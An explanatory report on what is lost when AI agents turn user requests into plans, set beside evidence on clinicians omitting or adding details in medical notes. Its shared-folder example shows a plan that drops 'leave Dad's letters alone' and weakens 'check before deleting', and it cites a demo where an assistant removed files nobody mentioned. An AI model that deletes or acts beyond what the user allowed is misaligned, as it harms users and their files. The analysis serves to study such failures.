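# What gets lost when AI assistants restate user requests in formal task language

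## What happens when a request is turned into a task?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. Given access to a folder, a codebase or a web browser, it can open files, run commands, and move or delete things, and it may work unattended for hours. People mostly instruct agents in ordinary language, as they would a colleague or a relative. Before acting, the agent usually rewrites the instruction as a list of steps, a specification or a fuller set of instructions, and then works from that version.

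In this report, the *request* is what the user says, word for word. *Intent* is what the user wants, including purposes, limits and preferences, stated or unstated. A *restatement* is any text that puts a request into another form for someone to work from, such as a specification, a summary or a doctor's note. A *plan* is a restatement that lists the steps an agent will take.

Intent is the hardest of the four to identify because it has layers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes among a user's immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata", which are standards the user has not stated and might not mention even when asked about goals. Someone who asks for a bug fix wants that bug gone, but also wants the whole program to work and would be annoyed to get the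 fix in a different programming language.

### From words to steps

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor offer a "plan mode", an early example of turning a request into a task. As *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes it, the agent first reads the files relevant to the request and traces how they depend on each other. It then drafts a plan that specifies which files to change and how. The developer reads, corrects and approves the plan before the agent changes any code. *Waypoint* treats the plan as a detailed instruction derived from the request, for both the agent that will carry it out and the person who has to check it.

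Plans tend to follow a set form. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a planner that fills in seven sections: goal, context, files to modify, files to create, implementation steps, verification criteria and risks. None of these is an obvious place for an instruction to leave something alone. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 software projects and found 85 saved plans. Of these, 54 had sections for implementation steps, 46 for files and locations, 40 for tests, and 21 for design constraints and decisions. One project supplied 66 of the 85 plans, so the counts are weak evidence about plans in general.

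The same routine has since reached people who do not program. Anthropic's *Cowork* announcement describes a user giving Claude a folder, after which Claude "will make a plan and steadily complete it". Anthropic warns that Claude may misread instructions and advises users to give very clear guidance about deleting files. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a planning agent for spreadsheets that reads the workbook and the conversation, asks questions if the request is ambiguous, and then writes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps.

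The plan matters more when the agent can see less of the original conversation. In the spreadsheet prototype, the agent that does the work sees the whole conversation as well as the plan, so it can still find a detail the plan omits. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documents an optional Claude Code setting that clears the planning context when the user approves the plan. The research feature in ChatGPT goes further. According to OpenAI's *Deep research* guide, one model asks the user clarifying questions, a model rewrites the request and the answers as a longer prompt, and the research model starts from that prompt. OpenAI's sample instructions for the rewriting step require the model to include every detail the user gave and forbid it to invent others, which suggests that OpenAI had both lost and invented details in mind.

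Agents also don't always follow their plans. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a bug-fixing agent under eight variations of its instructions, and found that how closely it followed the plan varied with the underlying model. Agents fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, and a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. The researchers supplied the plans, which were general procedures for repairing software, so the results apply only indirectly to plans that an agent drafts from a user's request.

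### The shared folder

In a hypothetical example, a user gives an agent access to a family's shared folder and writes: "Could you tidy the shared folder by Thursday? Mum's solicitor has to find things in it. I think there are duplicates you could clear out, but I'm not sure. Leave Dad's letters alone, and check with me before you delete anything. I dread opening it."

The agent replies with a plan: "Reorganise shared folder by Thursday. 1. Identify and remove duplicates. 2. Sort files by type. 3. Confirm deletions where appropriate."

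It looks competent, and a busy person might well approve it. Here it is against the request, piece by piece.

| In the request | In the plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the folder by Thursday | Reorganise shared folder by Thursday | Kept, more or less |
| Mum's solicitor has to find things | Nothing | Omission |
| There may be duplicates to clear out; the user is not sure | Identify and remove duplicates | Change of force |
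| Leave Dad's letters alone | Nothing | Omission |
| Check before deleting anything | Confirm deletions where appropriate | Change of force |
| I dread opening it | Nothing | Omission |
| Nothing | Sort files by type | Addition |
| Nothing | Nothing | Never said: which papers the solicitor needs |

An *omission* is something the speaker said that the restatement leaves out. The line about Dad's letters is a *scope exclusion*, an instruction about what must not be done or touched. Without it, if someone scanned a letter twice, the two scans may well count as duplicates, and step 1 would remove one of them. Omitting the sentence about the solicitor does slower damage. That sentence gave the reason for the whole job, and without it the agent can't tell whether a neat arrangement is also useful.

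A *change of force* keeps a point from the request but makes it stronger or weaker. "Check with me before you delete anything" is a *process instruction*, meaning that it governs how the agent works rather than what it produces. The plan weakens it to "where appropriate", which lets the agent decide when to ask. It is also the third step, so an agent that follows the steps in order will delete the duplicates before confirming. The plan also presents the duplicates as a fact, when the user was only guessing. The user may have doubted that there were any, or that clearing them out was wise, but step 1 leaves out both doubts. This kind of change is probably easier to miss than an omission, since a reader who looks for the point about deletions will find one.

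An *addition* is something in the restatement that the speaker never said. Nobody asked for the files to be sorted by type, and the solicitor may be worse off for it, because the deeds to a house would be grouped with a takeaway menu, since both are PDFs. A demonstration on Anthropic's site, *Organize files across your desktop*, comes close to this. The user asks Claude to organise scattered files "based on the contents inside of them", and Claude mostly sorts them by type, into folders for screenshots, photos, videos, documents and code projects. It also removes three empty files and four empty folders that the user had not mentioned. Most people would be glad to see those go, but the user learns of the removal from the summary afterwards.

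### What the user never said

The user never said which papers the solicitor needs, and the plan doesn't list them either. This is an *implicit requirement*, something the task needs that the user never stated. Omissions, changes of force and additions can all be found by comparing the plan with the request, and an agent can repair them by writing a better plan. Restating the request better can't supply an implicit requirement. Even a word-for-word copy, which would keep Dad's letters, the check before deleting and the dread, would still lack the list of papers. To get it, the agent has to ask the user or make a good inference.

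People have long supplied both without much noticing. *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) argues that software teams never wrote down their intent in full because they did not have to. A developer given a thin description of a job remembered earlier discussions, knew the system, and could ask a colleague. An agent fills the same gaps by guessing and returns something that looks complete. The paper adds that the person instructing the agent is often not the one who knows the answer. In the family's case, that may be Mum or the solicitor. One developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues similarly spoke of constraints that existed only "in someone's head".

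The agent can infer some of what the user left unsaid. The folder is shared, so other people use it and will want to know where their files went. The solicitor is an outsider, so folder names should make sense to a stranger. Other inferences are tempting but less safe. Mum has a solicitor and Dad left letters, so perhaps Dad has died and the papers concern his estate, or perhaps Mum is selling a house. If the agent writes its guess into the plan as a fact, it adds something the user never said, possibly something harmful. The prototype built by Kumar and colleagues has a sensible rule for this. When the user skips a question that the agent needs answered, the agent makes an assumption and shows it in the plan, where the user can delete it.

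In tests, agents have often failed to infer requirements that users left unstated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave 16 models 205 scenarios in which a simple request carried unstated constraints that the agent could discover by looking around. The best model passed 48.3% of them. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 51.8% when a request implied at most one requirement to 27.2% when it implied three or more. Adding plainly stated requirements had no such effect. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. An earlier experiment, *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), found that models often guessed unstated requirements correctly, but inconsistently, and that a model update was more likely to disrupt how they handled unstated requirements than stated ones. This suggests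 that a higher average score would not by itself make agents reliable.

The remaining option is to ask the user. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Yet products do not always encourage questions. Claude Code's automatic mode, the default on several paid plans, encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification, though Anthropic says it still asks when the user's instructions depend on it.

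Asking the user questions has a limit too, because some of their intent does not exist yet when they make the request. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) treats written requirements as a partial snapshot of what people want, since their wishes change as they learn. The user may have no preference about folder names until they see the folders.

### When leaving things out is right

Omission is not a fault in itself. A plan as long as the conversation behind it would save nobody any work, and people rarely read long plans. Six of the ten practitioners in the interviews by Felder and colleagues skimmed plans, capped the time they spent on them or passed them through, and one would read a page at most. Length can also hurt the agent's performance. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that putting every requirement into a single prompt made performance worse, because the models of the time did poorly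 with long, complex instructions.

*On Dispensability*, a study of ordinary conversation, describes how speakers who say "the same thing" a second time drop whatever they think is unnecessary for saying it. What counts as unnecessary depends on the purpose. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer hold that people in conversation aim for the shared belief that the listener has understood "well enough for current purposes". Applied to a plan, this standard allows an omission if someone working from the plan alone would still do what the speaker needed and nothing the speaker would object to.

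"Could you" is only politeness and can be left out of the plan, but the mention of Dad's letters has to stay. The sentence about dread doesn't affect where any file should go, so a plan for moving files can omit it. It does affect how the agent should check deletions. Forty separate prompts would follow the instruction but disregard the user's dread, because each one would send them back into the folder when one short list would do. Whether the sentence can be left out therefore depends on which part of the work the plan covers, and the agent makes that judgement even though the user is the one affected.

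### Why medicine is the comparison

People, like software, can lose information when they restate someone else's words. In *Formulation*, an encyclopedia entry on how people summarise each other's talk, Kurhila and Radice (2023) describe three features of such summaries, taken from Heritage and Watson (1979): deletion, selection and transformation. In their example, a "Slimmer of the Year" tells an interviewer about years of feeling old and shut in, and one weekend of despair. The interviewer summarises this in one blunt sentence that keeps the worst moment, drops most of the rest and states what the speaker had only hinted at. The speaker agrees at once and carries on. Kurhila and Radice also note that therapists use such summaries to interpret what the client says, steer the session and gather history for later use, as well as to check their understanding.

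Clinicians do this every day when they turn a patient's account, told in whatever order things come to mind, into a note with a set format for other clinicians to work from. Researchers have recorded these conversations and can compare them with the notes to see what went missing. Few other fields have both records. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because patients mostly describe things, whereas users mostly give instructions. A doctor who wrote a thin note was also present for the conversation and may remember what the note left out.

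## What do clinicians leave out when patients' words become a chart?

Researchers have compared clinicians' notes with recordings of the visit. They have also asked patients to fill in a questionnaire about their symptoms, then looked for those symptoms in their charts. Questionnaires are cheaper and nobody has to listen in on the visit, but unlike recordings, they can't show whether the clinician left a symptom out or the patient never mentioned it.

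### Recorded visits

For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues filmed 49 visits with 11 clinicians at five US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Two reviewers independently compared the transcript of each visit with the clinician's note. They sorted topics by who raised them first and by whether they were biomedical (such as a symptom or a medicine) or psychosocial (such as trouble getting enough food). The table shows how many notes included the topics each person raised.

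| Who raised it | Biomedical | Psychosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 15 of 49 notes (31%) | 22 of 49 notes (45%) |
| Clinician | 24 of 49 notes (49%) | 45 of 49 notes (92%) |

Whether a matter was included in the notes depended on who raised it as well as what kind of matter it was. Nearly every note included the psychosocial matters that clinicians brought up, but fewer than half included those that patients brought up. There was a similar but smaller gap for biomedical matters. The notes were also more likely to include psychosocial matters than biomedical ones, whoever raised them, which most people would not expect of a medical record.

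The percentages count notes, not issues. Reviewers marked a note down if it omitted any issue the patient raised, so a note that kept four of five complaints failed just like a note that kept none. The paper nonetheless concludes that notes left out most of the issues patients raised, and the Regenstrief Institute's *Study finds that issues patients raise during medical appointments often don't appear* (2024) repeats the claim. The figures can't support it, because they are just as consistent with clinicians who wrote down most of what patients told them but usually missed something.

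Counting by note also makes the topics people discuss most look worse documented. If a patient mentions six physical complaints and one money worry, the note has six chances to omit a physical complaint and one to omit the money worry. That alone could explain why biomedical matters did worse. The 92%, like the other three percentages, is out of 49 visits, though clinicians presumably did not raise something psychosocial in every one. If reviewers passed the remaining notes because there was nothing to leave out, the 92% overstates how well clinicians recorded the psychosocial matters they raised.

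Notes covered patient-raised issues less completely than clinician-raised ones, but more accurately. They accurately represented patient-raised issues in 31 of 49 cases (63%) and clinician-raised issues in 21 (43%). Nearly half of the notes referred to something that reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. The researchers suspect this is because of templates, which insert ready-made text that a clinician may not check.

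Someone who read only the note would have noticed little of this. On a five-point scale, reviewers gave the notes 4.6 for internal consistency and 4.5 for comprehensibility, but 3.7 for thoroughness. Only 25 of the 49 notes gave a reason for the visit, much as the plan for the family's folder left out the solicitor. Only one note indicated how severe or well controlled every condition was, and 19 didn't indicate this for any condition.

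The study was small and covered one health system, and 45 of the 49 patients were men. The researchers ran no significance tests. The difference between 22 and 45 notes is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 15 and 22 may well be due to chance.

Clinicians who know that a camera is running may also write fuller notes than usual. Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, avoided this by sending trained actors who posed as patients and secretly recorded the visits. (The two Weiners led separate studies.) Eight actors presented four scripted cases to 36 physicians in 105 visits. The physicians left 455 findings out of their notes and charted 181 that had never taken place. That is about four omissions and nearly two additions per note, and 90% of notes had at least one error.

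The additions tended to support higher bills. The note justified a higher bill than the recording did in 21 visits, and a lower one in only four. American insurers pay partly based on what the note documents, so a physician has a reason to write down an examination whether or not it happened. The 455 omissions are harder to interpret because there is no total number of findings to compare them with, and because they include things the physician did as well as things the actor said.

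Additions were even more common in an emergency department study, *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), in which observers followed nine physicians through 180 encounters. According to Healthcare IT Today's *Physicians May Be Documenting Care That They Don't Provide* (2019), the observers could confirm only 38.5% of the body systems that physicians documented asking about and 53.2% of those they documented examining. Physicians often fill these two parts of the note with automatic text and dictate the patient's story separately, so the story may be more reliable. Twelve physicians had agreed to take part, but three withdrew over privacy concerns after the researchers revealed what they had been checking.

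Clinicians left information out of charts before electronic templates existed, so templates can't explain the omissions. Romm and Putnam (1981), in *The Validity of the Medical Record*, compared verbatim transcripts of outpatient visits with the records. Of all the units of information found in either source, 59% were in the record. The figure was 92% for the chief complaint (the main problem that brought the patient in), 71% for the present illness, and 29% for other medical history. Units that appeared only in the record counted as recorded, so the share of spoken information that reached the record was, if anything, lower.

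The 92% seems inconsistent with the Veterans Affairs study, in which 25 of 49 notes included a reason for the visit, but the two teams probably counted different things. A clinician can describe a sore knee in full without recording that the knee was why the patient came.

In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 bedside discussions on surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals, where senior clinicians led the discussions and interns wrote the notes. An experienced clinician graded each point discussed by how much harm omitting it could cause. The interns correctly recorded 67.6% of the 1,230 major points, such as a change of diet or a booking for surgery, recorded 4.1% incorrectly, and omitted 28.3%. They omitted minor points only somewhat more often, leaving out 40.6% of 545.

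Treloar and colleagues counted points, so their data can be used to estimate how much a count of incomplete notes could mislead. Each discussion had about nine major points. If interns dropped 28.3% of them at random, only about one note in twenty would contain all nine. A study that counted notes would report about 95% of them as incomplete, and a careless reader might conclude that interns had left out nearly everything.

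The best intern recorded 88.9% of major points correctly and the worst 35.5%, and the length of their experience made no measurable difference. Some errors were worse than omissions. One patient said "I still feel nauseous… it's very uncomfortable", and the intern wrote "Denies nausea or vomiting", an error that would be missed by checking only whether the note mentioned nausea.

The ward study probably undercounts additions to the note. The researchers started from the discussion and looked for each point in the note, so they could not count findings that were in the note but that nobody had mentioned. They also did not follow the patients to see whether the gaps did any harm.

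Clinicians leave out some of what they say themselves, as well as what patients say. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes a comparison of records with audio recordings. Records showed blood pressure measurement in 83% of the cases where it took place, advice to stop smoking in 31%, and alcohol counselling in 29%. Clinicians almost never charted counselling that had not taken place. The low counselling figures are hard to reconcile with the 92% of notes that included the psychosocial matters clinicians raised, unless many of those notes came from visits where clinicians raised none. Notes may also have improved since the older study, or a note may mention that a patient drinks without mentioning the advice.

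### Questionnaires beside the chart

*Agreement of Ocular Symptom Reporting Between Patient-Reported Outcomes and Medical Records* (Valikodath, Newman-Casey and colleagues, 2017) compared questionnaires from 162 patients at a Michigan eye clinic with their medical records. The patients filled in the questionnaire while they waited, and their doctors did not know about it, according to Michigan Medicine's *To Provide Better Eye Care, Ask More Questions in Advance*. The questionnaire and the record disagreed about glare for 48.1% of patients, blurry vision for 33.8%, pain or discomfort for 26.5% and redness for 24.7%. For seven of the eight symptoms compared, when the two disagreed, the patient had usually reported a symptom that the doctor had not recorded. Blurry vision was the exception, with disagreements in both directions.

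The two sources matched exactly for only 38 of the 162 patients. They never matched exactly for a patient who reported three or more symptoms, according to Melissa Weiss, who summarised the study for the medical site Consultant360. Exact agreement is as strict a measure as the count of complete notes, so it was bound to fall as patients reported more symptoms, but the result is still a useful warning for anyone with several things to say.

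A printed list of symptoms also jogs the memory. Maria Woodward, one of the eye researchers, said in Medical Xpress' *Comparison of medical record to self-report of eye symptoms shows wide variation* (2017) that when people are "presented things in different ways, they tell you different things". A patient who ticks "glare" on a form may never have thought to mention it. Some of the gap between questionnaire and chart therefore comes from what patients leave out of the conversation, and more careful note-taking would not close that part.

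The wording of a form can also affect how much a chart seems to leave out. *Agreement Between Patient-reported Symptoms and Their Documentation in the Medical Record* (Pakhomov and colleagues, 2008) compared forms completed by 1,119 Mayo Clinic patients with their doctors' notes. Software searched the notes for chest pain, breathlessness and cough, and nurses checked the context of each mention. Among patients who had reported the symptom, the notes had no positive mention of it for 31% with chest pain, 38% with breathlessness and 45% with cough. But the form asked whether patients had ever experienced the symptom, and a doctor has little reason to record a cough from years ago. The doctors could also open the completed form in the same system, so some may have seen no need to copy it out.

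In English general practice the gap looks far wider. Calanzani, Pannebakker and colleagues (2022), in *Who are the patients being offered the faecal immunochemical test*, studied 310 people whose doctors had ordered a stool test that helps detect bowel cancer. Patients reported a median of five symptoms, while doctors recorded a median of one. The mismatch was worst for fatigue, which patients reported in 178 cases and doctors recorded in 35, with the two sources agreeing no more often than expected by chance.

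Two features of the study's design inflate this gap. Doctors listed their patients' symptoms on the test request form, where one good reason may be enough, and they may have written more in their own notes. Patients returned the questionnaire a median of 42 days after the laboratory processed the request, by which time symptoms could have come or gone. The researchers still see a risk in request forms that list few symptoms, because tools that estimate a patient's chance of cancer rely on recorded symptoms. Doctors did tend to record a symptom more often when the patient rated it as severe, especially bleeding, abdominal pain and weight loss.

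*Symptom Burden in Long-Term Survivors of Head and Neck Cancer* (Pocobelli, Ziebell and colleagues, 2019) compared the symptoms that 42 five-year survivors reported for the past 24 hours with six months of their doctors' notes. Although the notes covered a much longer period, they usually lacked the symptoms that patients reported. Pain was the exception. Doctors had noted it for most of the patients who reported it, and also for more than half of those who reported none that day. The groups are very small, and five of the patients had not seen a clinician in person during those six months.

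In *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making* (2021), 106 patients told a computer program that they had been sweating during their chest pain. Clinicians had recorded sweating for only 14 of them, and for 9 other patients.

To make these results comparable, the next table shows what share of the patients who reported a symptom had it mentioned in their chart or, in the English study, their test request.

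| Symptom the patient reported | Also recorded by a clinician | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Pain (cancer survivors) | 75% | Pocobelli and colleagues |
| Chest pain | 69% | Pakhomov and colleagues |
| Breathlessness | 62% | Pakhomov and colleagues |
| Cough | 55% | Pakhomov and colleagues |
| Difficulty swallowing or chewing | 36% | Pocobelli and colleagues |
| Abdominal pain | 33% | Calanzani and colleagues |
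| Change in bowel habit | 31% | Calanzani and colleagues |
| Dry mouth | 21% | Pocobelli and colleagues |
| Rectal bleeding | 17% | Calanzani and colleagues |
| Sweating with chest pain | 13% | *Computerized history-taking* |
| Fatigue | 11% | Calanzani and colleagues |
| Bloating | 7% | Calanzani and colleagues |
| Problems with taste | 4% | Pocobelli and colleagues |

The studies' designs differ too much to rank symptoms across them, but symptoms can be compared within each study. Wherever pain appears, clinicians recorded it relatively often, and they recorded vaguer or more bearable complaints such as fatigue, bloating and a lost sense of taste less often. This fits Romm and Putnam's finding from transcripts that the main complaint nearly always reached the record and the rest of the history mostly did not. A symptom's importance to the diagnosis only partly protected it from being left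 out. Rectal bleeding, which can be a sign of bowel cancer, and sweating with chest pain, which can be a sign of a heart attack, are both in the lower half of the table.

What clinicians record also depends on where the patient is. *Making Symptoms Visible* (2026) compared medical records with symptom reports from children with cancer. When a child rated pain at one of the top two levels, the record mentioned pain for 62.5% of the reports made in hospital and 22% of those made at home. The records never mentioned tingling or numbness in the hands and feet. The clinical team did not see the children's answers during the study, so clinicians may have had no conversation to record for many of the reports from home.

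### Moods and worries

The evidence is mixed on whether charts leave out psychological matters more than physical ones. Michael Weiner and colleagues found that notes covered patients' psychosocial matters somewhat more often than their biomedical ones, though the counting problems described above apply here too. In *Concordance between patient-reported and physician-documented comorbidities and symptoms* (2023), a study of people with advanced breast cancer, anxiety was among the three symptoms that patients reported most often and the three that physicians documented most often.

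A symptom can rank high in both sources and still be missing for many of the people who have it. The breast cancer researchers measured agreement patient by patient with kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Anxiety scored 0.25, about the same as pain. Of the 42 symptoms, only breathlessness and cough reached 0.40, the study's threshold for moderate agreement. Pain during intercourse and problems with sexual interest scored around zero, so embarrassment among patients, clinicians or both may matter more than whether a symptom is physical.

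Some researchers compare questionnaires with the standard codes clinicians enter for diagnosis and billing, rather than with notes. Castro (2023) describes one such comparison at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network around Boston. Patients answered questions about symptoms, including anxiety and depression, through an online portal in the five days before a visit or on a tablet in the waiting room. Pocobelli and colleagues also searched the codes of their cancer survivors and found none for the patients who reported problems with taste or speech.

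A code and a questionnaire can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. A clinician may keep coding depression for someone whose treatment is working and who feels well that week, and some patients may not want to report low mood on a waiting-room tablet. Unlike a note, a code records only that a condition exists and leaves out everything else the patient said about it.

That matters for the comparison with AI agents, because these studies mostly count symptoms, findings and topics, while a user's request consists largely of purposes, limits and preferences. Suppose a patient says, "I'm frightened of ending up like my father, and I don't want to go back on those tablets." If the clinician enters the code for anxiety, a researcher who compares the code with a questionnaire will count a match, even though the code leaves out the patient's father and not wanting to go back on the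 tablets.

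## Why do the same things go missing, and should AI agents lose them too?

The code for anxiety has no field for a patient's father, so even a carefully chosen code would leave him out. But clinicians also leave things out of free-text notes, which have room for anything, so the format can't be the only cause.

Michael Weiner and colleagues suggested four reasons why a clinician might leave something the patient raised out of the visit note. The clinician may not recognise it as a problem, may forget it before writing the note, may think it has already been dealt with, or may give other matters priority. The researchers did not test these reasons or ask the clinicians whether they knew that their notes differed from the visits. The evidence for most of the proposed causes is similarly indirect.

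### Forms and templates

The Veterans Affairs record system gives clinicians a single block of free text for each note, plus optional templates. A template can insert ready-made text and copy in lists of medicines, allergies and test results from elsewhere in the record. It can also make notes more thorough, probably because the clinician relies less on memory. But Weiner and colleagues suspect that clinicians who depend heavily on a template may stop recording the kinds of issue it doesn't list.

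The study's own counts leave it unclear whether templates cause omissions. Templates can insert both vital signs and medication lists, but vital signs were in 45 of the 49 notes and medication lists were in only 32. The study did not compare notes written with and without templates. The case against templates is stronger for additions, because ready-made text describes an examination whether or not it took place.

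A format can also change what it keeps. *'Is it in your basic personality?'*, a study of diagnostic interviews for personality disorders, found that patients tended to explain their behaviour by their circumstances and relationships. The clinicians needed stable traits for the diagnosis, so they turned accounts of particular situations into general descriptions of the patient. A clinician who wrote a note this way would mention everything the patient brought up and still claim more than the patient did.

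### The two voices

Even with unlimited space, a clinician has to recognise that something belongs in the note. In *The Discourse of Medicine* (1984), a study of how doctors take a patient's history, the social psychologist Elliot Mishler gave an influential account of why doctors and patients differ on this. He distinguished two "voices", or ways of making sense of a problem. The voice of medicine reflects the technical and scientific assumptions that doctors work with. The voice of the lifeworld reflects what Mishler called "the natural attitude of everyday life" (quoted in *Clinical communication in inflammatory bowel disease*). Doctors and patients can each speak in either voice.

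Hydén and Mishler (1999), in *Language and Medicine*, describe how the voice of medicine comes to dominate. The doctor asks a question, the patient answers, and the doctor asks another, often without acknowledging the answer. The questions follow a model of disease that the patient may not know, so they can seem unconnected. Doctors also tend to disregard whatever the patient adds beyond the answer. The resulting history lists symptoms in chronological order. The patient's own story would also include what the symptoms stop them from doing and what they have already tried.

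Suppose a patient tells their doctor that they are frightened of ending up like their father and don't want to go back on "those tablets". The doctor asks which tablets they were, and then what dose. Both are sensible questions, and the patient will probably answer them. But by then the conversation is about the drug, and no longer about why the patient doesn't want it.

The same thing can happen with a kind question. *What to take up from the patient's talk?* examines a psychiatric interview in which a patient talked about the burdens of dental care and the clinician then asked what made the patient happy or gave them strength. The question invited the patient to talk about personal experience, but it came from the clinician's list of topics and did not respond to what the patient had just said.

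Mishler's critics think he made the division too simple and blamed doctors too much. Hydén and Mishler report some of these criticisms. Atkinson studied how doctors talk to each other and found several medical voices that can conflict. These voices are based on a doctor's own experience, stories shared among colleagues, and published research. Ten Have and Maynard argued that patients contribute to the doctor's dominance, because they expect an expert to lead and some stay silent even when the doctor gives them an opening. Heritage and Maynard (2006), in *Problems and Prospects in the Study of Physician-Patient Interaction*, argue that many studies of this kind closely interpret a small number of conversations, so it is hard to know whether other conversations are similar or whether another observer would interpret the original ones the same way.

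*Giving voice to the lifeworld. More humane, more effective medical care?* (Barry, Stevenson and colleagues, 2001) tested Mishler's claim that suppressing the lifeworld makes care worse, using transcribed consultations and interviews with patients and doctors from 35 general practice cases. Consultations worked well when both sides kept to medical talk about a simple, acute physical complaint. Outcomes were poorest when patients talked about their lives and the doctor ignored or blocked it, which happened mostly with chronic physical complaints. Some doctors behaved differently in different consultations, so the pattern isn't a fixed trait of the doctor. Thirty-five cases are too few to give reliable rates, but they suggest that a purely technical account is adequate for some problems and harmful for others.

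### What the patient never gets to say

If a doctor changes the subject early, the patient may never mention something they would otherwise have brought up. Comparing a recording of the visit with the doctor's note can't reveal this loss, because the patient never said what is missing.

In *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues analysed recordings of 112 American medical visits. Clinicians elicited the patient's reason for the visit in only 40 of them. They then interrupted 27 of those 40 patients, after a median of 11 seconds. Three earlier studies of general medical visits found average times of 18 seconds in 1984, 23 seconds in 1999 and 16.5 seconds in 2004.

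The lower figure doesn't show that doctors have become less patient. The earlier figures are means, which a few long statements can pull up, and one patient in the newer study spoke for 234 seconds before the doctor interrupted. Also, nearly half of the visits in the newer study were with specialists, who may have known from the referral why the patient was there.

"Interruption" also covers more than talking over someone. Singh Ospina and colleagues counted any remark that left the patient's statement unfinished, even "tell me more about this pain". Closed questions, which invite a yes, a no or a short fact, made up 59% of the interruptions. In a letter about another team's study, Marvel, Epstein and Beckman noted that its definition required the physician to break in before the patient had completed a thought, and suggested that their own criteria would have given different results.

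Mohammed and Yeung (2019), in *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, objected that the newer study contradicts itself. Uninterrupted patients finished in a median of 6 seconds, so they argued that at least half of patients should have finished before an interruption at 11 seconds. But the uninterrupted patients were not the same people as the interrupted ones. Someone with little to say finishes before the doctor can interrupt, and Singh Ospina and colleagues think many of the completed statements came from patients who said they had no concerns. The 6-second median therefore doesn't measure how long a patient with several worries would need. Older studies that let patients talk freely found a mean of 92 seconds, and *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* gives an average of 30 seconds.

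Doctors often interrupt for good reasons. According to the same paper on pre-consultation forms, many general practitioners interrupt because the patient is repeating medical history the doctor already knows. This fits the suggestion that clinicians leave out what they think is settled. But interrupting also stops the patient from saying whatever would have come next.

Marvel (1999) found that patients rarely completed their opening description after the physician redirected it. *Doctor-patient communication* puts the chance of returning to the full list of concerns at 8%. *Review of interruptions in a pediatric subspecialty outpatient clinic* reports from the same research that patients allowed to finish needed only about 6 seconds more on average. When physicians never asked about concerns, new ones came up late in the visit 34.9% of the time, compared with 14.9% when they did ask.

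*Modes of Interaction in Naturally Occurring Medical Encounters With General Practitioners* (Lian, Nettleton and Wifstad, 2021) describes one such late concern. A 70-year-old woman answered 21 questions about her symptoms, most of them closed. She asked about her recent blood tests nearly 11 minutes into the visit, less than a minute before she left. All ten English consultations the researchers studied closely began with the doctor's questions, which lasted up to nine minutes.

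In a study of 800 visits to a Los Angeles children's hospital, published in 1972 and summarised by Heritage and Maynard, a quarter of parents said they had not mentioned their greatest concern because they lacked the opportunity or encouragement. This is more direct evidence of loss than any count of seconds, although it relies on what parents reported. None of these studies tracked whether interrupted concerns reached the note, so they can't show how much of the gap in patients' charts comes from interruptions.

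### Delay, and who will read the note

There is little evidence that forgetting causes omissions, though it is an obvious explanation. The Veterans Affairs clinicians could write their notes during the visit or up to 24 hours later. Weiner and colleagues compared the quality of each clinician's notes with how often that clinician had finished notes on time over the previous six months, and saw no clear pattern. This was a weak test, with only 11 clinicians and no record of how long each note took, so delay may still matter.

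There is better evidence that clinicians change what they write depending on who will read it. American medical records may be used in court and for billing, and the physicians whom Saul Weiner and colleagues secretly recorded documented too much for billing more often than too little. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* reviews surveys of clinicians whose patients could read their notes. In one, 69% of American mental health clinicians said they wrote fewer details, and in another, two in three Swedish oncologists said they wrote less candidly. These are self-reports, but clinicians have little reason to say falsely that their notes are less candid.

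Patients may also hold back because of who is listening. Physicians interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* suspected that software recording the visit made some patients reconsider what to share. One patient refused to be recorded even after the physician promised to delete the recording. The physician thought the patient didn't want "somebody else to formulate an opinion or note on him".

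### Predictions for AI agents

If similar causes affect AI agents, their plans should lose some kinds of content more often than others. The table gives five predictions, each with the reasoning behind it and a result that would count against it.

| Prediction | Reasoning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans lose items that have no slot in the format | Clinicians who rely on a template may skip what it doesn't list | Items survive equally often with and without a slot |
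| Plans lose limits on how to do the work | A list of steps has room for actions but often none for restrictions on them | Process instructions and scope exclusions survive as often as instructions about what to produce |
| Plans lose reasons | Doctors' questions separate symptoms from the patient's life, and only about half of the Veterans Affairs notes gave a reason for the visit | Reasons survive as often as the tasks they explain |
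| Plans drop doubts or turn them into facts | A step tells the agent to do something, and "perhaps" is hard to carry out | Guesses in the request remain guesses in the plan |
| Plans gain whatever the format expects | Templates insert text whether or not anyone said it | Agents leave a heading empty when the user said nothing about it |

The prediction about doubt has the weakest support from medicine. None of the recording studies counted how often a note preserved a patient's uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from the personality interviews, where clinicians turned accounts of particular situations into general claims.

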